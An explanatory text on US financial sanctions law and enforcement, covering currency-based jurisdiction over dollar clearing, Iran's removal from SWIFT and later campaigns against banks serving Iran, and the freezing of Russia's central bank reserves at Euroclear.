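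A French bank can commit a US crime by serving a Sudanese customer. The payment from the Nairobi furniture shop to the Hanoi chair factory, described earlier, helps explain why. Suppose OFAC has put the factory on its list of blocked companies, and the Nairobi bank knows this.

1. The shop and the factory agree on a price of $100,000. Neither is American and the chairs will never enter the United States, so US primary sanctions do not yet apply.
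2. The Nairobi bank orders Bank A in New York to pay Bank B for the Hanoi bank's account. It leaves out the factory's name, because Bank A would freeze the money if it saw the name.
3. Bank A finds nothing suspicious and makes the payment. A US bank has now provided a service for a blocked company on US soil, which OFAC's rules forbid. Bank A has broken the rules without knowing it.
4. The Nairobi bank brought this about. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which makes it unlawful to "cause" a violation as well as to commit one. The Nairobi bank is therefore liable, even if none of its staff has ever set foot in New York.
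5. If two or more people planned the payment together, prosecutors can charge them with conspiracy.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful. OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving that.

Prosecutors took the fifth route with BNP Paribas. The plea document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *USA v BNP Paribas Statement of Facts SDNY* (2019), contains a single count of conspiracy to violate IEEPA and an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, which underlies the sanctions on Cuba. Unlike the Nairobi bank, BNP Paribas also had a branch in New York, which needed a licence from the state's banking regulator. This gave the authorities further leverage over the bank.

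BNP Paribas, which Bharara called the world's fourth-largest bank, lost a great deal of money and some of its dollar clearing for a time, while Banco Delta Asia, one of the smallest banks in Macau, lost all direct access to dollars for more than a decade. The laws and conduct differed, but size probably explains much of the difference in outcome. Cutting BNP Paribas off completely would have hurt its many lawful customers and the banks it dealt with, including American ones.

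### A shipment of tobacco

A foreign company can come under US law through a much weaker link than a New York branch. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Abely and Anderson, 2026) describes the case of Godfrey Phillips India, a Mumbai tobacco manufacturer that agreed in 2023 to pay $332,500 for violating US sanctions on North Korea. The company had shipped tobacco from India to North Korea. The goods never entered the United States, and the customer paid through a chain of intermediaries outside the country, but the payments were in dollars and US banks cleared them.

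The United States claims the right to regulate a deal between foreigners because the payment cleared through US banks, a claim lawyers call currency-based jurisdiction. The US government treats such cases as primary sanctions, since part of the transaction takes place on US territory. Some scholars class them as secondary sanctions, because their purpose is to control trade between two other countries.

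### The dispute over international law

No treaty defines how far a state may extend its sanctions laws. The limits come from customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. A common test is whether the state has a "genuine connection" to what it regulates, though some lawyers ask instead whether the regulation is reasonable. Abely and Anderson list six accepted bases for regulation: conduct on the state's territory, effects on its territory, conduct by its nationals, conduct that injures its nationals, threats to its fundamental security interests, and certain international crimes wherever they happen.

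The law professor William Dodge argues that dollar clearing alone satisfies none of the bases for jurisdiction. Dodge considers effects the most plausible basis. On that theory, foreigners who arrange to pay in dollars produce an effect in the United States by causing clearing to happen in New York. Dodge replies in Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2026) that an effect must be substantial to count, and that a payment that begins and ends abroad does not disrupt the US financial system when it clears there. The payment may make US sanctions less effective, but it does so outside the United States. Another scholar, Patrick Terry, argues that clearing is too small a part of a business deal to place the deal on US territory.

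Dodge also argues from US law that the president has no authority to impose sanctions on the basis of clearing alone. IEEPA lets the president restrict transactions only by persons, or involving property, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and American courts try to read acts of Congress so that they do not violate international law. Congress could override international law, but Dodge finds nothing in IEEPA that does so.

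The best defence of the US position is that Bank A is an American company acting in New York with money on its own books, so the United States can plainly forbid it to serve a blocked company. A foreigner who gets Bank A to do so anyway causes a forbidden act on US soil, much as someone who posts contraband across a border causes an offence where it arrives. On this view, the United States is regulating conduct on its own territory and does not need to show a substantial effect. The dollars in the Nairobi bank's account at Bank A are also arguably property subject to US jurisdiction, which would answer the point about IEEPA. The foreigners could also have chosen another currency.

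This defence is strong when someone has hidden names from Bank A, because the deception was aimed at a bank in the United States. It is weaker against an exporter who accepted dollars from a customer and may never have thought about New York. The dollar's place in world trade also makes the choice of currency less free than it sounds. Taken to its limit, the defence would give the United States a say over much of the trade between other countries because of a few entries in American banks' books. Dodge's objection seems most persuasive in cases like the tobacco shipment and least persuasive where a bank deliberately evaded New York's checks.

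BNP Paribas pleaded guilty, so it did not contest the question at trial. Any bank that depends on dollar clearing in New York has good reason to settle, even if it thinks it would win in court.

### How much depends on it

Abely and Anderson measure how much US enforcement would change if the critics were right, without deciding whether they are. They reviewed all 127 enforcement actions that OFAC published between January 2017 and January 2025 and recorded the US connection each one described. In 18 cases, the only connection they could find was correspondent banking, and in eight more it was at least part of the connection. Those 26 cases made up a fifth of the actions but about 60 percent of the roughly $3.2 billion in penalties and settlements.

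The 60 percent figure depends heavily on a few large cases. By their numbers, the share would fall to about half without Standard Chartered's settlement of around $650 million, and rise to about 87 percent without the $969 million settlement by Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that had US customers. Either way, clearing supplied at least part of the legal basis for a large share of the money. They conclude that currency-based jurisdiction is a "cornerstone" of US sanctions practice, and that enforcement would have to change radically if this jurisdiction proved unlawful.

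OFAC may already be relying less on dollar clearing as its only basis for jurisdiction. Abely and Anderson found that none of its 15 enforcement actions between the start of President Trump's second term and 15 May 2026 relied on clearing alone. Each involved a US person or conduct in the United States. Fifteen cases are too few to establish a change of policy, since only about one action in seven relied on clearing alone under the previous two administrations. At that rate, 15 actions in a row would include none by chance about 10 percent of the time.

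A court ruling in Dodge's favour would still leave the United States with most of its power over dollar payments. The Treasury could keep ordering US banks to freeze or refuse payments for anyone on its list. It could also keep using Section 311, whose orders bind only US banks even when they do damage abroad. And it could threaten foreign banks with secondary sanctions, which do not require a dollar payment.

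## Iran from 2010 to 2026: removal from SWIFT, secondary sanctions and attempts to get round them

By 2010 the United States had shut Iran out of dollar clearing. US banks could still handle a payment for an Iranian bank if it passed from one third-country bank to another, until the Treasury banned these "U-turn" payments in November 2008. Iranian companies moved more of their trade into euros and other currencies, beyond the reach of US primary sanctions. In June 2010 Congress passed the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA), which targeted the foreign banks that handled this trade.

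### The choice CISADA gave foreign banks

The part of the law that concerns banks works in four steps.

1. The Treasury blocks an Iranian bank for helping Iran's weapons programmes or supporting terrorism, or blocks a company tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests.
2. A foreign bank handles payments for the blocked bank or company. The payments may be in euros or yuan and need never touch New York.
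3. The Treasury finds that the foreign bank did this knowingly and that the business was significant.
4. The Treasury either sets strict conditions on the foreign bank's accounts at US banks or orders US banks to close them.

The foreign bank need not break any US law along the way, because the order in step 4 binds only US banks.

The tests in step 3 are loose. A bank acts "knowingly" if it should have known what it was doing. The test for "significant" business sets no dollar figure below which a bank is safe. According to OFAC's *Iran Sanctions*, the Treasury may consider the size, number and frequency of the transactions, whether managers knew about them, how closely they involved a blocked bank or the IRGC, whether anyone used deception, and any other factor it thinks relevant.

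A bank with Iranian clients has to weigh a small, fairly certain gain against a large, uncertain loss. Let *g* be what it earns from Iran each year, *L* what it would lose each year without its US accounts, and *p* the chance that the Treasury closes them. The Iranian business is worth keeping only if *g* > *pL*. To use invented figures, a bank that earns $5 million a year from Iran and $500 million from business that needs dollars should leave Iran once it puts the risk above 1 percent. The Treasury can therefore change many banks' behaviour while punishing very few. But if a bank has almost no dollar business, *L* is close to zero and the threat does little, however likely the punishment.

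China's Bank of Kunlun came close to that. It began as a credit cooperative in Karamay, an oil town in Xinjiang, and later came under the control of the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation. In July 2012 the Treasury found that Kunlun had knowingly handled significant transactions for several blocked Iranian banks, and it barred US banks from holding accounts for Kunlun, according to *OFAC iran FAQ 207*.

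Kunlun kept taking payments for Iranian oil in yuan. It had already lost its US accounts, so it was a safer channel for that trade than a big Chinese bank with dollar business to protect. The ban was still in force in May 2026, almost 14 years later, according to a copy of the US list in *BANK OF KUNLUN CO LTD*.

The Treasury listed Kunlun among the banks that may not hold US accounts, but it did not take the further step of blocking the bank. A private commentary in *OFAC iran FAQ 211* stresses this distinction and concludes that secondary sanctions do not attach to Kunlun itself. Other Chinese banks could therefore keep dealing with it at less risk to their own accounts.

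Kunlun still had some exposure to US pressure. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in October 2018 that the bank would stop accepting Iranian payments as US sanctions returned. Its owner does business around the world and has far more to lose than the bank.

### The campaign to remove Iran from SWIFT

CISADA put pressure on foreign banks one at a time, whereas removing Iranian banks from SWIFT would disrupt their dealings with all foreign banks at once. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran (UANI), a US advocacy group, began a public campaign for their removal. It accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme and cited SWIFT's own figures, which showed that Iranian institutions had used the network about two million times in 2010.

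On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that would let the president sanction SWIFT if it went on serving blocked Iranian banks. SWIFT's directors were executives of its member banks, many of which needed US accounts, so the bill threatened the directors as well as SWIFT itself. In August, after SWIFT had disconnected Iranian banks, Congress enacted a version of the provision, which was still law in 2018.

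SWIFT said it followed EU law. On 15 March, EU governments agreed to change that law to forbid "specialised financial messaging services" for Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and they wrote the ban into Regulation 267/2012. On 17 March, SWIFT disconnected about 30 banks. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iranian banks that the EU had not sanctioned stayed connected.

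The order of events fits Farrell and Newman's view that the EU would probably not have done this without American pressure. But European governments also had their own reasons to act against Iran. They had agreed in January, before the committee voted, to stop buying Iranian oil.

### What the 2012 removal achieved

Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration, but nobody can attribute that fall to Iran's disconnection from SWIFT. In the same period, the EU embargo took effect, European insurers stopped covering tankers that carried Iranian oil, and a US law of December 2011 threatened foreign banks that paid Iran's central bank for oil. Those measures would have cut exports even if every Iranian bank had stayed connected. The same problem affects the claim, often repeated in news reports,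 that the disconnection deprived Iran of almost half of its oil export revenue and 30 percent of its foreign trade.

Iran found other ways to collect its money. US prosecutors accused senior officials of Halkbank, a Turkish state bank, of illegally moving about $20 billion of Iranian oil revenue. Amiri and Wilks (2026), in *US issues sanctions on Turkish bank*, report that Halkbank announced a settlement on 3 September 2026, nine years into the case. If the prosecutors' figure is right, one bank moved several months' worth of Iran's oil income while sanctions were meant to isolate the country.

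The sanctions' effect on diplomacy is also hard to isolate. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from financial and oil sanctions. The Irish Times' *Economic D-Day on Iran must overcome a troubled history* (2026) reports that many experts believe the escalating sanctions helped bring about the deal, though they took years to do so. The text of the deal is better evidence that removal from SWIFT mattered to Iran, because it names SWIFT among the services the EU would restore.

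Other things besides sanctions had also changed by then. In 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek a settlement, and the United States dropped its demand that Iran enrich no uranium. Iran had also added thousands of centrifuges during the years of pressure. Sanctions as a whole probably made the deal more attractive to Iran, but they had not stopped the programme, and nobody knows how much of their effect came from removing Iranian banks from SWIFT.

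SWIFT reconnected most of the Iranian banks in early 2016, but large European banks still avoided Iran, much as banks had refused to handle the money at Banco Delta Asia. That May, US Secretary of State John Kerry encouraged them to take lawful Iranian business. Stuart Levey, who had led the Treasury's campaign against Banco Delta Asia and was by then HSBC's chief legal officer, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing new business involving Iran. He objected that Washington was urging European banks to do business that it still forbade to American banks.

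### 2018: the EU objects and SWIFT complies

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal, and the last of the US sanctions returned on 5 November. The EU, France, Germany and the UK declared their "deep regret" and an "unwavering" commitment to the deal, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran bet might be a long shot* (2018). This disagreement made 2018 a better test of American power than 2012, when the United States and Europe had both wanted to punish Iran.

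EU law no longer required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, but US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin warned that SWIFT could itself face sanctions if it kept serving those that Washington listed. Within days, SWIFT suspended some of them, citing the stability of the financial system. It may have chosen that wording because EU law by then forbade European companies from complying with the US sanctions.

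Farrell and Newman's first condition is jurisdiction over the hub. The EU, not the United States, had jurisdiction over SWIFT. The United States still prevailed because SWIFT's members depended on a second hub, dollar clearing, which was under US jurisdiction. A government may therefore be unable to protect a network in its own territory if the network's owners and users need something that another government controls.

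The economic damage was similar to that of 2012. David Mortlock of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told reporters in November 2018 that Iran faced "similar economic pressure" to that before the 2015 agreement. But Iran did not accept a new deal, and in 2019 it began to exceed the agreement's limits on enrichment.

The two episodes also differed in what Washington demanded and how far Iran could trust its promises. In the later one, Axios described Secretary of State Mike Pompeo as demanding something close to full capitulation before any new deal, and Washington had just withdrawn the relief it had promised Iran. A target has less reason to make concessions if it doubts that they will end the sanctions.

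### Why the blocking statute failed

The EU tried to protect European companies with its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96. It adopted the statute in 1996 against US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it to the restored Iran sanctions in August 2018. The statute forbids EU companies from complying with the listed US laws unless the European Commission gives permission. It also stops EU courts from enforcing US judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for damages.

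The statute created a second legal risk for companies with American business, which were still exposed to US sanctions. Germany's maximum fine for a breach was €500,000, while BNP Paribas had paid the American authorities almost $9 billion. Total, a French oil company with a stake in a large Iranian gas field, said in May 2018 that US banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. It left the project that summer.

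A company could also stop dealing with Iran and give a commercial reason, or none at all. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, challenged this in Germany after Telekom Deutschland cancelled its phone and internet contracts. In December 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU's blocking statute applied even if no US authority had ordered the cancellation, and that the company might have to show that US sanctions were not its reason. But the court told the German judges to consider whether upholding the contracts would do the company disproportionate harm. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. The harm test made the statute weakest for companies with the most American business, which were also the ones Washington could pressure most easily.

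### INSTEX: trade without cross-border payments

In January 2019 France, Germany and the UK founded INSTEX, a company in Paris that would let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across the border. Suppose a French company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian grocer buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian exporter. INSTEX and a partner institution in Iran match the two debts. The grocer pays the French company, and the hospital pays the exporter in rials through the partner institution, so no bank has to make a payment to or from Iran.

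INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, before its shareholders decided in early 2023 to close it. It struggled partly because it could pay European exporters only as much as European importers owed to Iran, unless someone lent the difference. In 2019 the EU sold Iran more than €4 billion of goods and bought less than €1 billion. Buying oil would have closed the gap, but it was too risky for European companies. INSTEX handled only food and medicine, which were already largely exempt from US sanctions.

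Even this modest trade depended on willing companies and banks. In May 2019 a senior Treasury official warned the head of INSTEX that people involved in it could lose access to the US financial system. An exporter with American customers, or a bank with an account in New York, had little reason to take that risk over a few shipments. INSTEX avoided sending money through the US financial system, but its users still needed that system for the rest of their business.

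The European governments blamed Iran for INSTEX's failure, saying it had repeatedly refused to let transactions go ahead. Iran did want oil revenue more than a channel for medicine, but its obstruction does not explain why so few European companies wanted to use INSTEX.

### Operation Economic Outcast

European objections had faded by 2026. France, Germany and the UK had accused Iran of breaking the nuclear deal, and in September 2025 they triggered the return of UN sanctions. The EU then restored its own. The Treasury described the EU, the UK and the Gulf countries as partners in its new campaign, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Highlights Post on Iran-Focused Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

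When the campaign began, the United States had been at war with Iran for about six months and was blockading its oil exports. Shavit, Weinberg and Shine (2026), in *From Military Force to Economic Isolation*, an analysis for an Israeli security institute, describe a shift from military to economic pressure while shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had not recovered and the nuclear dispute was unresolved.

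A smaller financial campaign, Economic Fury, had started in April. Thomson Reuters' *OFAC targets Iran shadow banking networks and issues new Iran-related compliance guidance* (2026) reports that OFAC added 35 names to the sanctions list and warned about "teapots", the independent Chinese refineries that buy Iranian oil.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August. The White House's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) says it was meant to "sever every remaining economic lifeline" of the Islamic Republic. OFAC sanctioned about 60 targets on the first day. The Cato Institute's *Cato Experts Weigh In on New Iran Sanctions* (2026) reports that the Treasury also extended secondary sanctions to digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. Axios' *Trump's Iran "D-Day" leaves sanctions hammer hanging* (2026) reports that foreign governments received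 another ultimatum, with time to wind down their dealings before any penalty.

The main actions against banks over the next three months rested on different legal powers.

| Date (2026) | Bank | Legal power | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | UAE branches of Banque Misr (Egypt) | Section 311, proposed rule | Would close those branches' access to US correspondent accounts |
| 4 September | Golden Global Investment Bank (Türkiye) | OFAC designation | US persons must freeze its assets and refuse its business |
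| 14 September | VTB (Russia) | Executive Order 13902, on top of an existing Russia listing | Gives Washington a second reason to penalise foreign banks that deal with it |
| 15 October | International Development Bank (Iraq) | Executive Order 13902 | US persons must freeze its assets and refuse its business |
| 2 December | UAE branches of United Bank Limited (Pakistan) | Section 311, proposed rule | Would close those branches' access to US correspondent accounts |

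Executive Order 13902, issued in 2020, lets the Treasury block anyone who operates in certain parts of Iran's economy, including finance. It also allows penalties on foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions for people or companies blocked under it. Section 311 is the money-laundering power the Treasury used against Banco Delta Asia.

FinCEN accused 103 Iranian front companies of moving $1.8 billion through the Emirati branches of Banque Misr, Egypt's second-largest bank, according to Pape (2026), in *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr*. Its proposed rule covered only those branches, not the rest of the bank. Hussein and Amiri (2026), in *US targets Egyptian bank's UAE branches*, saw the use of a proposed rule instead of full sanctions as a sign that Washington was reluctant to punish big trading partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said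 he wanted to give countries time to withdraw from Iran, to avoid upending the global financial system.

The Treasury accused Golden Global, an Istanbul bank founded in 2019, of existing to bring Iran's oil revenue from China to Türkiye and turn it into cash and gold. Amiri and Wilks write that few Turks had heard of the bank. The amounts were modest, in the tens of millions of dollars according to Israel National News' *US sanctions Turkish bank over alleged Iran, IRGC financial network* (2026).

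The United States had already cut VTB, a large Russian bank, off from the dollar over the invasion of Ukraine when it sanctioned the bank again over alleged deals with Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals* explains that the new listing could expose foreign banks and businesses to penalties. Part of that risk already existed, because VTB's old entry, reproduced beside the new one in OFAC's *Iran-related Designation; Issuance of Amended Venezuela-related General License and Frequently Asked Question* (2026), carried a warning of secondary sanctions under the Russia programme. The Iran listing may matter more if Washington ever lifts the Russian sanctions, because VTB would stay blocked.

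The Treasury said Iranian companies had founded International Development Bank, an Iraqi bank, to supply Iran with dollars, and that the bank had abused a system through which Iraqi banks could buy dollars. On the same day, the State Department used Executive Order 14404, an order about Cuba's financial sector, to list BICSA, a Cuban bank that had served a blocked Iranian bank, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iran's Shadow Banking Networks, Iraqi Bank* (2026).

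The case of United Bank Limited closely resembles Banque Misr's. The Treasury estimates that the bank's Emirati branches have processed over $775 million since January 2024 for companies that may belong to Iranian networks. FinCEN's proposal expressly excludes the parent bank in Pakistan and its other foreign branches. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited* (2026) reports that the public has 30 days to comment once the proposal appears in the official gazette.

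The Treasury limited the two Section 311 proposals to branches in the United Arab Emirates, which let it act against large banks without risking the kind of run that followed its action against Banco Delta Asia. The parent banks keep their dollar accounts and have a strong incentive to clean up or close the Emirati business themselves.

### The October notice and the latest measures

On 5 October OFAC sent a general warning to foreign banks that still did business with Iran or its financial sector. Geo News' *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026) reported that penalties could come with no further notice. The Treasury would impose them under CISADA. OFAC explains that the Treasury publishes any strict conditions in the official gazette and adds any bank it bans to the list on which Kunlun appears. Unlike Section 311, this process has no public proposal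 that would give a bank time to respond.

*US warns foreign financial institutions not to do business with Iran* (Oduah, 2026) described the warning as covering any business with Iran. CISADA is narrower and applies only to knowing and significant transactions with certain targets. But a compliance officer who reads the news is likely to respond to the broad warning rather than the law. The warning therefore raised *p* in the earlier formula for every bank with an Iranian client, at almost no cost to the Treasury.

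OFAC tightened its licensing policy on 10 September 2026, announcing that it would normally refuse applications for special permission to deal with Iran (*Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast*, 2026). The exceptions include risks to life and cases where the law requires a licence. A bank that is unsure whether a payment is lawful now has less chance of getting permission to make it, which has probably added to de-risking.

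The Treasury has kept adding names to its sanctions list, including more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and officials on 23 November. According to the Treasury's account in Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026), Iranian banks set up affiliates called rahbar companies, which manage thousands of front companies, most of them in Dubai and Hong Kong, and Iran's central bank oversees the arrangement. The president's legal powers may also have grown. *Latest Research System Updates* (2026) lists an October executive order that implements a new statute, the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026.

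### Yuan for oil, dollars for other things

Before the blockade, China bought about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports. Much of the oil went to small independent refineries, known as teapots, which paid in yuan through small Chinese banks. Like Kunlun, these refineries and banks have little dollar business, so closing their US accounts would not hurt them much. The Treasury could threaten the larger Chinese banks that deal with them, but those banks handle much of the world's dollar trade with China, and cutting them off would hurt American companies too.

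Iran has nonetheless continued to use dollars, probably in part because yuan are most useful for buying Chinese goods and sellers elsewhere often want dollars. FinCEN reported in October 2025 that about $9 billion linked to suspected Iranian shadow banking had passed through US correspondent accounts in 2024. The money gets past the checks in New York because the payment message names a Dubai trading company rather than an Iranian bank. The company is not on any sanctions list, and its bank in Dubai may not know who owns it, or may not ask.

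Such payments are hard to find. Spread over about 250 working days, $9 billion is $36 million a day, while CHIPS alone carries about $2 trillion a day, roughly 55,000 times as much. FinCEN found the payments afterwards in reports that banks had filed with the US government, so the panopticon effect helped reveal what the chokepoint had failed to stop. The $9 billion is only a rough estimate, because some of those payments may have been innocent and others must have escaped notice.

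The amounts alleged in the two Emirati cases, against Banque Misr and United Bank Limited, add up to about $2.6 billion over more than two years, compared with $9 billion in 2024 alone. Even if all of the $2.6 billion was in dollars, most of the traffic would still have to be found after both channels were closed, and front companies can open accounts at other banks.

### Will it work?

Supporters argue that Iran is weaker than in earlier rounds. The Heritage Foundation's *Trump Gives Every Nation an Easy Choice* contends that the war has made economic pressure much more likely to succeed and that Iran has alienated neighbours who might have helped it. Staff of UANI, the group behind the 2012 SWIFT campaign, expect the sanctions to bring public anger at the regime to a "boiling point", according to Fox Business' *Treasury's 'Economic D-Day' against Iran*.

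The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that has long favoured tough sanctions on Iran, argues in *Operation Economic Outcast's Success Depends on Aggressive, Sustained Enforcement* (2026) that the campaign could seriously curb evasion if Washington enforces it rigorously. One visible test of enforcement would be whether every foreign branch of Bank Melli closes, as Bessent had demanded.

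Sceptics doubt that Washington will enforce it against China and India. The Cato Institute points out that every earlier administration, including Trump's first, declined to cut them off because the damage to the United States would be too great. In early September Amiri and Wilks judged that the effort to make Iran's partners choose had "fallen flat", and that talk of an economic D-Day had turned into warnings and negotiations. The Treasury has acted against several more banks since then, but none of the banks in the table is Chinese or Indian.

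Financial sanctions may not have caused the fall in Iran's oil exports. Exports dropped sharply in August, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Jeremy Paner Discusses US Shift Toward Economic Isolation of Iran with CNBC*, but the campaign began only in the last week of that month. By November, no Iranian oil was at sea outside the military blockade, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran's Oil Sector*. If that is right, the blockade has stopped the yuan oil trade that financial sanctions could not reach. The bank measures can still make it harder for Iran to spend what it earned earlier, and the Treasury says the managers of Iran's front companies increasingly fail to return the money to Iran.

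The two sides are also judging the measures against different goals. Paner, a sanctions lawyer, told CNBC that Washington used to aim at limiting Iran's revenue and now wants to isolate the country completely. The bank measures can plausibly raise the cost of moving money and frighten some banks away, as sanctions did after 2012 and 2018. Complete isolation is much harder, since a few banks with no business in New York to lose are enough to keep some trade going. Even complete isolation would not necessarily make Iran give in, since it responded to the severe pressure after 2018 by enriching more uranium.

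## Russia since 2022: partial removal from SWIFT, frozen reserves and pressure on third-country banks

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its economy was several times the size of Iran's, and much of Europe heated its homes with Russian gas. The United States and the EU wanted to cut Russian banks off from the financial system without stopping payments for the fuel they imported, so they imposed sanctions in stages and deliberately left gaps in them.

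| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | The US orders its banks to close Sberbank's accounts within 30 days, and blocks VTB |
| 26–28 February 2022 | The US, the EU and their allies freeze the reserves of Russia's central bank |
| March 2022 | The EU removes seven Russian banks from SWIFT |
| June 2022 | The EU removes Sberbank and two more Russian banks |
| December 2023 | A US order threatens foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry |
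| June 2024 | The US Treasury widens that threat to cover dealings with Sberbank, VTB and many others |
| December 2025 | The EU makes its freeze of the reserves open-ended |

### Which banks left SWIFT

More than 300 Russian banks used SWIFT before the invasion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2022). The first seven to lose access were VTB, Bank Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Rossiya Bank, Sovcombank and the state development bank VEB. Sberbank and Gazprombank, two of the largest, stayed connected, mainly because of Europe's reliance on Russian energy, according to the journal.

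Sberbank, which held about a third of Russian banking assets, lost its SWIFT connection in June 2022, under the same sanctions package that banned most Russian oil shipped to the EU by sea. Gazprombank stayed connected because European companies paid for gas through it. In the US, OFAC made a similar exception by licensing energy payments through several sanctioned Russian banks, and it kept renewing the licence until March 2025.

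Russia used the exception too. In March 2022 President Putin ordered gas buyers from "unfriendly" countries to pay through Gazprombank, which would convert their euros into roubles. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and in April Gazprom stopped supplying them.

Some banks removed from SWIFT could still exchange payments with foreign banks. The Russian Agricultural Bank made a dollar payment through JPMorgan, and *Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence* (2022) reports that some of the first seven banks removed began using CIPS, China's system for payments in yuan. ABA Banking Journal therefore overstated the effect when it wrote that a bank without SWIFT cannot exchange payments with foreign banks anywhere in the world. It is hard to say how much damage the removals did on their own, because several of the same banks lost their dollar accounts within weeks.

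### The frozen reserves

A central bank keeps reserves abroad, mostly as bonds and deposits, to support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis. The allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, roughly half the total. Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds bonds and shares for banks and governments and settles trades in them. Euroclear holds more than €45 trillion of assets and is a hub for securities much as SWIFT is for payment messages.

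When a bond belonging to Russia's central bank matures, the borrower repays Euroclear, which would normally pass the money on. EU law now forbids that, so the cash piles up at Euroclear. At the end of June 2026 sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

In 2018, Russia's central bank tried to protect its reserves by moving a large part of them out of dollars and into euros and yuan. This put the money beyond the reach of the United States, but the EU could still freeze the euros, and in 2022 the two froze Russia's reserves together.

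The freeze alarmed Chinese analysts more than any other part of the sanctions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Learning Lessons From Russian Response to Financial War*. Experts at the Communist Party's Central Party School concluded that no country's reserves are safe in the West if its interests diverge from the West's. The United States had frozen Iran's reserves in 1979, so the foundation is not quite right that such a move was considered off limits even at the height of the Cold War. But Iran's reserves were far smaller, and Washington acted largely alone.

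### The dispute over using the money

Euroclear earns interest on the trapped cash, and the EU holds that this interest does not belong to Russia's central bank. Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026) put the interest at €5 billion for 2025, of which €3.3 billion was set aside for an EU levy that helps Ukraine. By July 2026 Euroclear had paid about €6.6 billion under the levy and was due to pay another €1.4 billion that month. The interest has been falling along with interest rates.

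The €202 billion itself is much harder to use, because Euroclear owes it to its Russian clients. If the EU confiscated the cash and a court later ruled that the debt to Russia still stood, Euroclear would have to find up to €202 billion. Its core capital is about €9.2 billion, less than 5 percent of that.

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a way round this. Euroclear would lend the cash to the EU, the EU would lend it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. The Commission said this was not confiscation, because Russia's claim on Euroclear would remain in place. But Euroclear would hold an EU promise to repay instead of cash. The danger was that if the sanctions ended and Russia asked for its money, Euroclear would have to pay at once, perhaps years before the EU repaid it.

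Belgium did not want to carry that risk. Belga News Agency's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls* reports that its prime minister, Bart De Wever, opposed the plan, and that EU leaders dropped it and agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly on the markets. The same month, the EU made the freeze open-ended. Until then, all 27 governments had to agree to renew it every six months, so any one of them could have released the money.

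Russia has contested the freeze in court. On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for the central bank in its claim against Euroclear, and on 16 July another rejected Euroclear's appeal. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) put the damages at more than $250 billion and reported that Euroclear had sued in Belgium to block the ruling. Euroclear does not recognise the Moscow court's jurisdiction, and EU law does not recognise the claim. The judgment can still hurt Euroclear's clients who have assets in Russia, and Moscow could try to enforce it in a friendly third country. The rating agency Fitch considered the legal and liquidity risks remote over the next 12 to 18 months. In September the central bank also challenged the EU regulation that keeps it from recovering the money, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges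 EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

In August 2026, EU foreign ministers reopened the question of using the assets in a letter that accepted that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, 2026, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*). Belgium had objected over that risk the year before, and nobody has yet found a way to address its objection that every government will pay for. In November, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, told the Belgian paper *Le Soir* that no amount of capital would let the company survive a one-sided confiscation or forced transfer, and that Belgian taxpayers might have to help because the state is a shareholder (reported in Kommersant, 2026, *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы*). She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures for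 Euroclear's capital support her warning.

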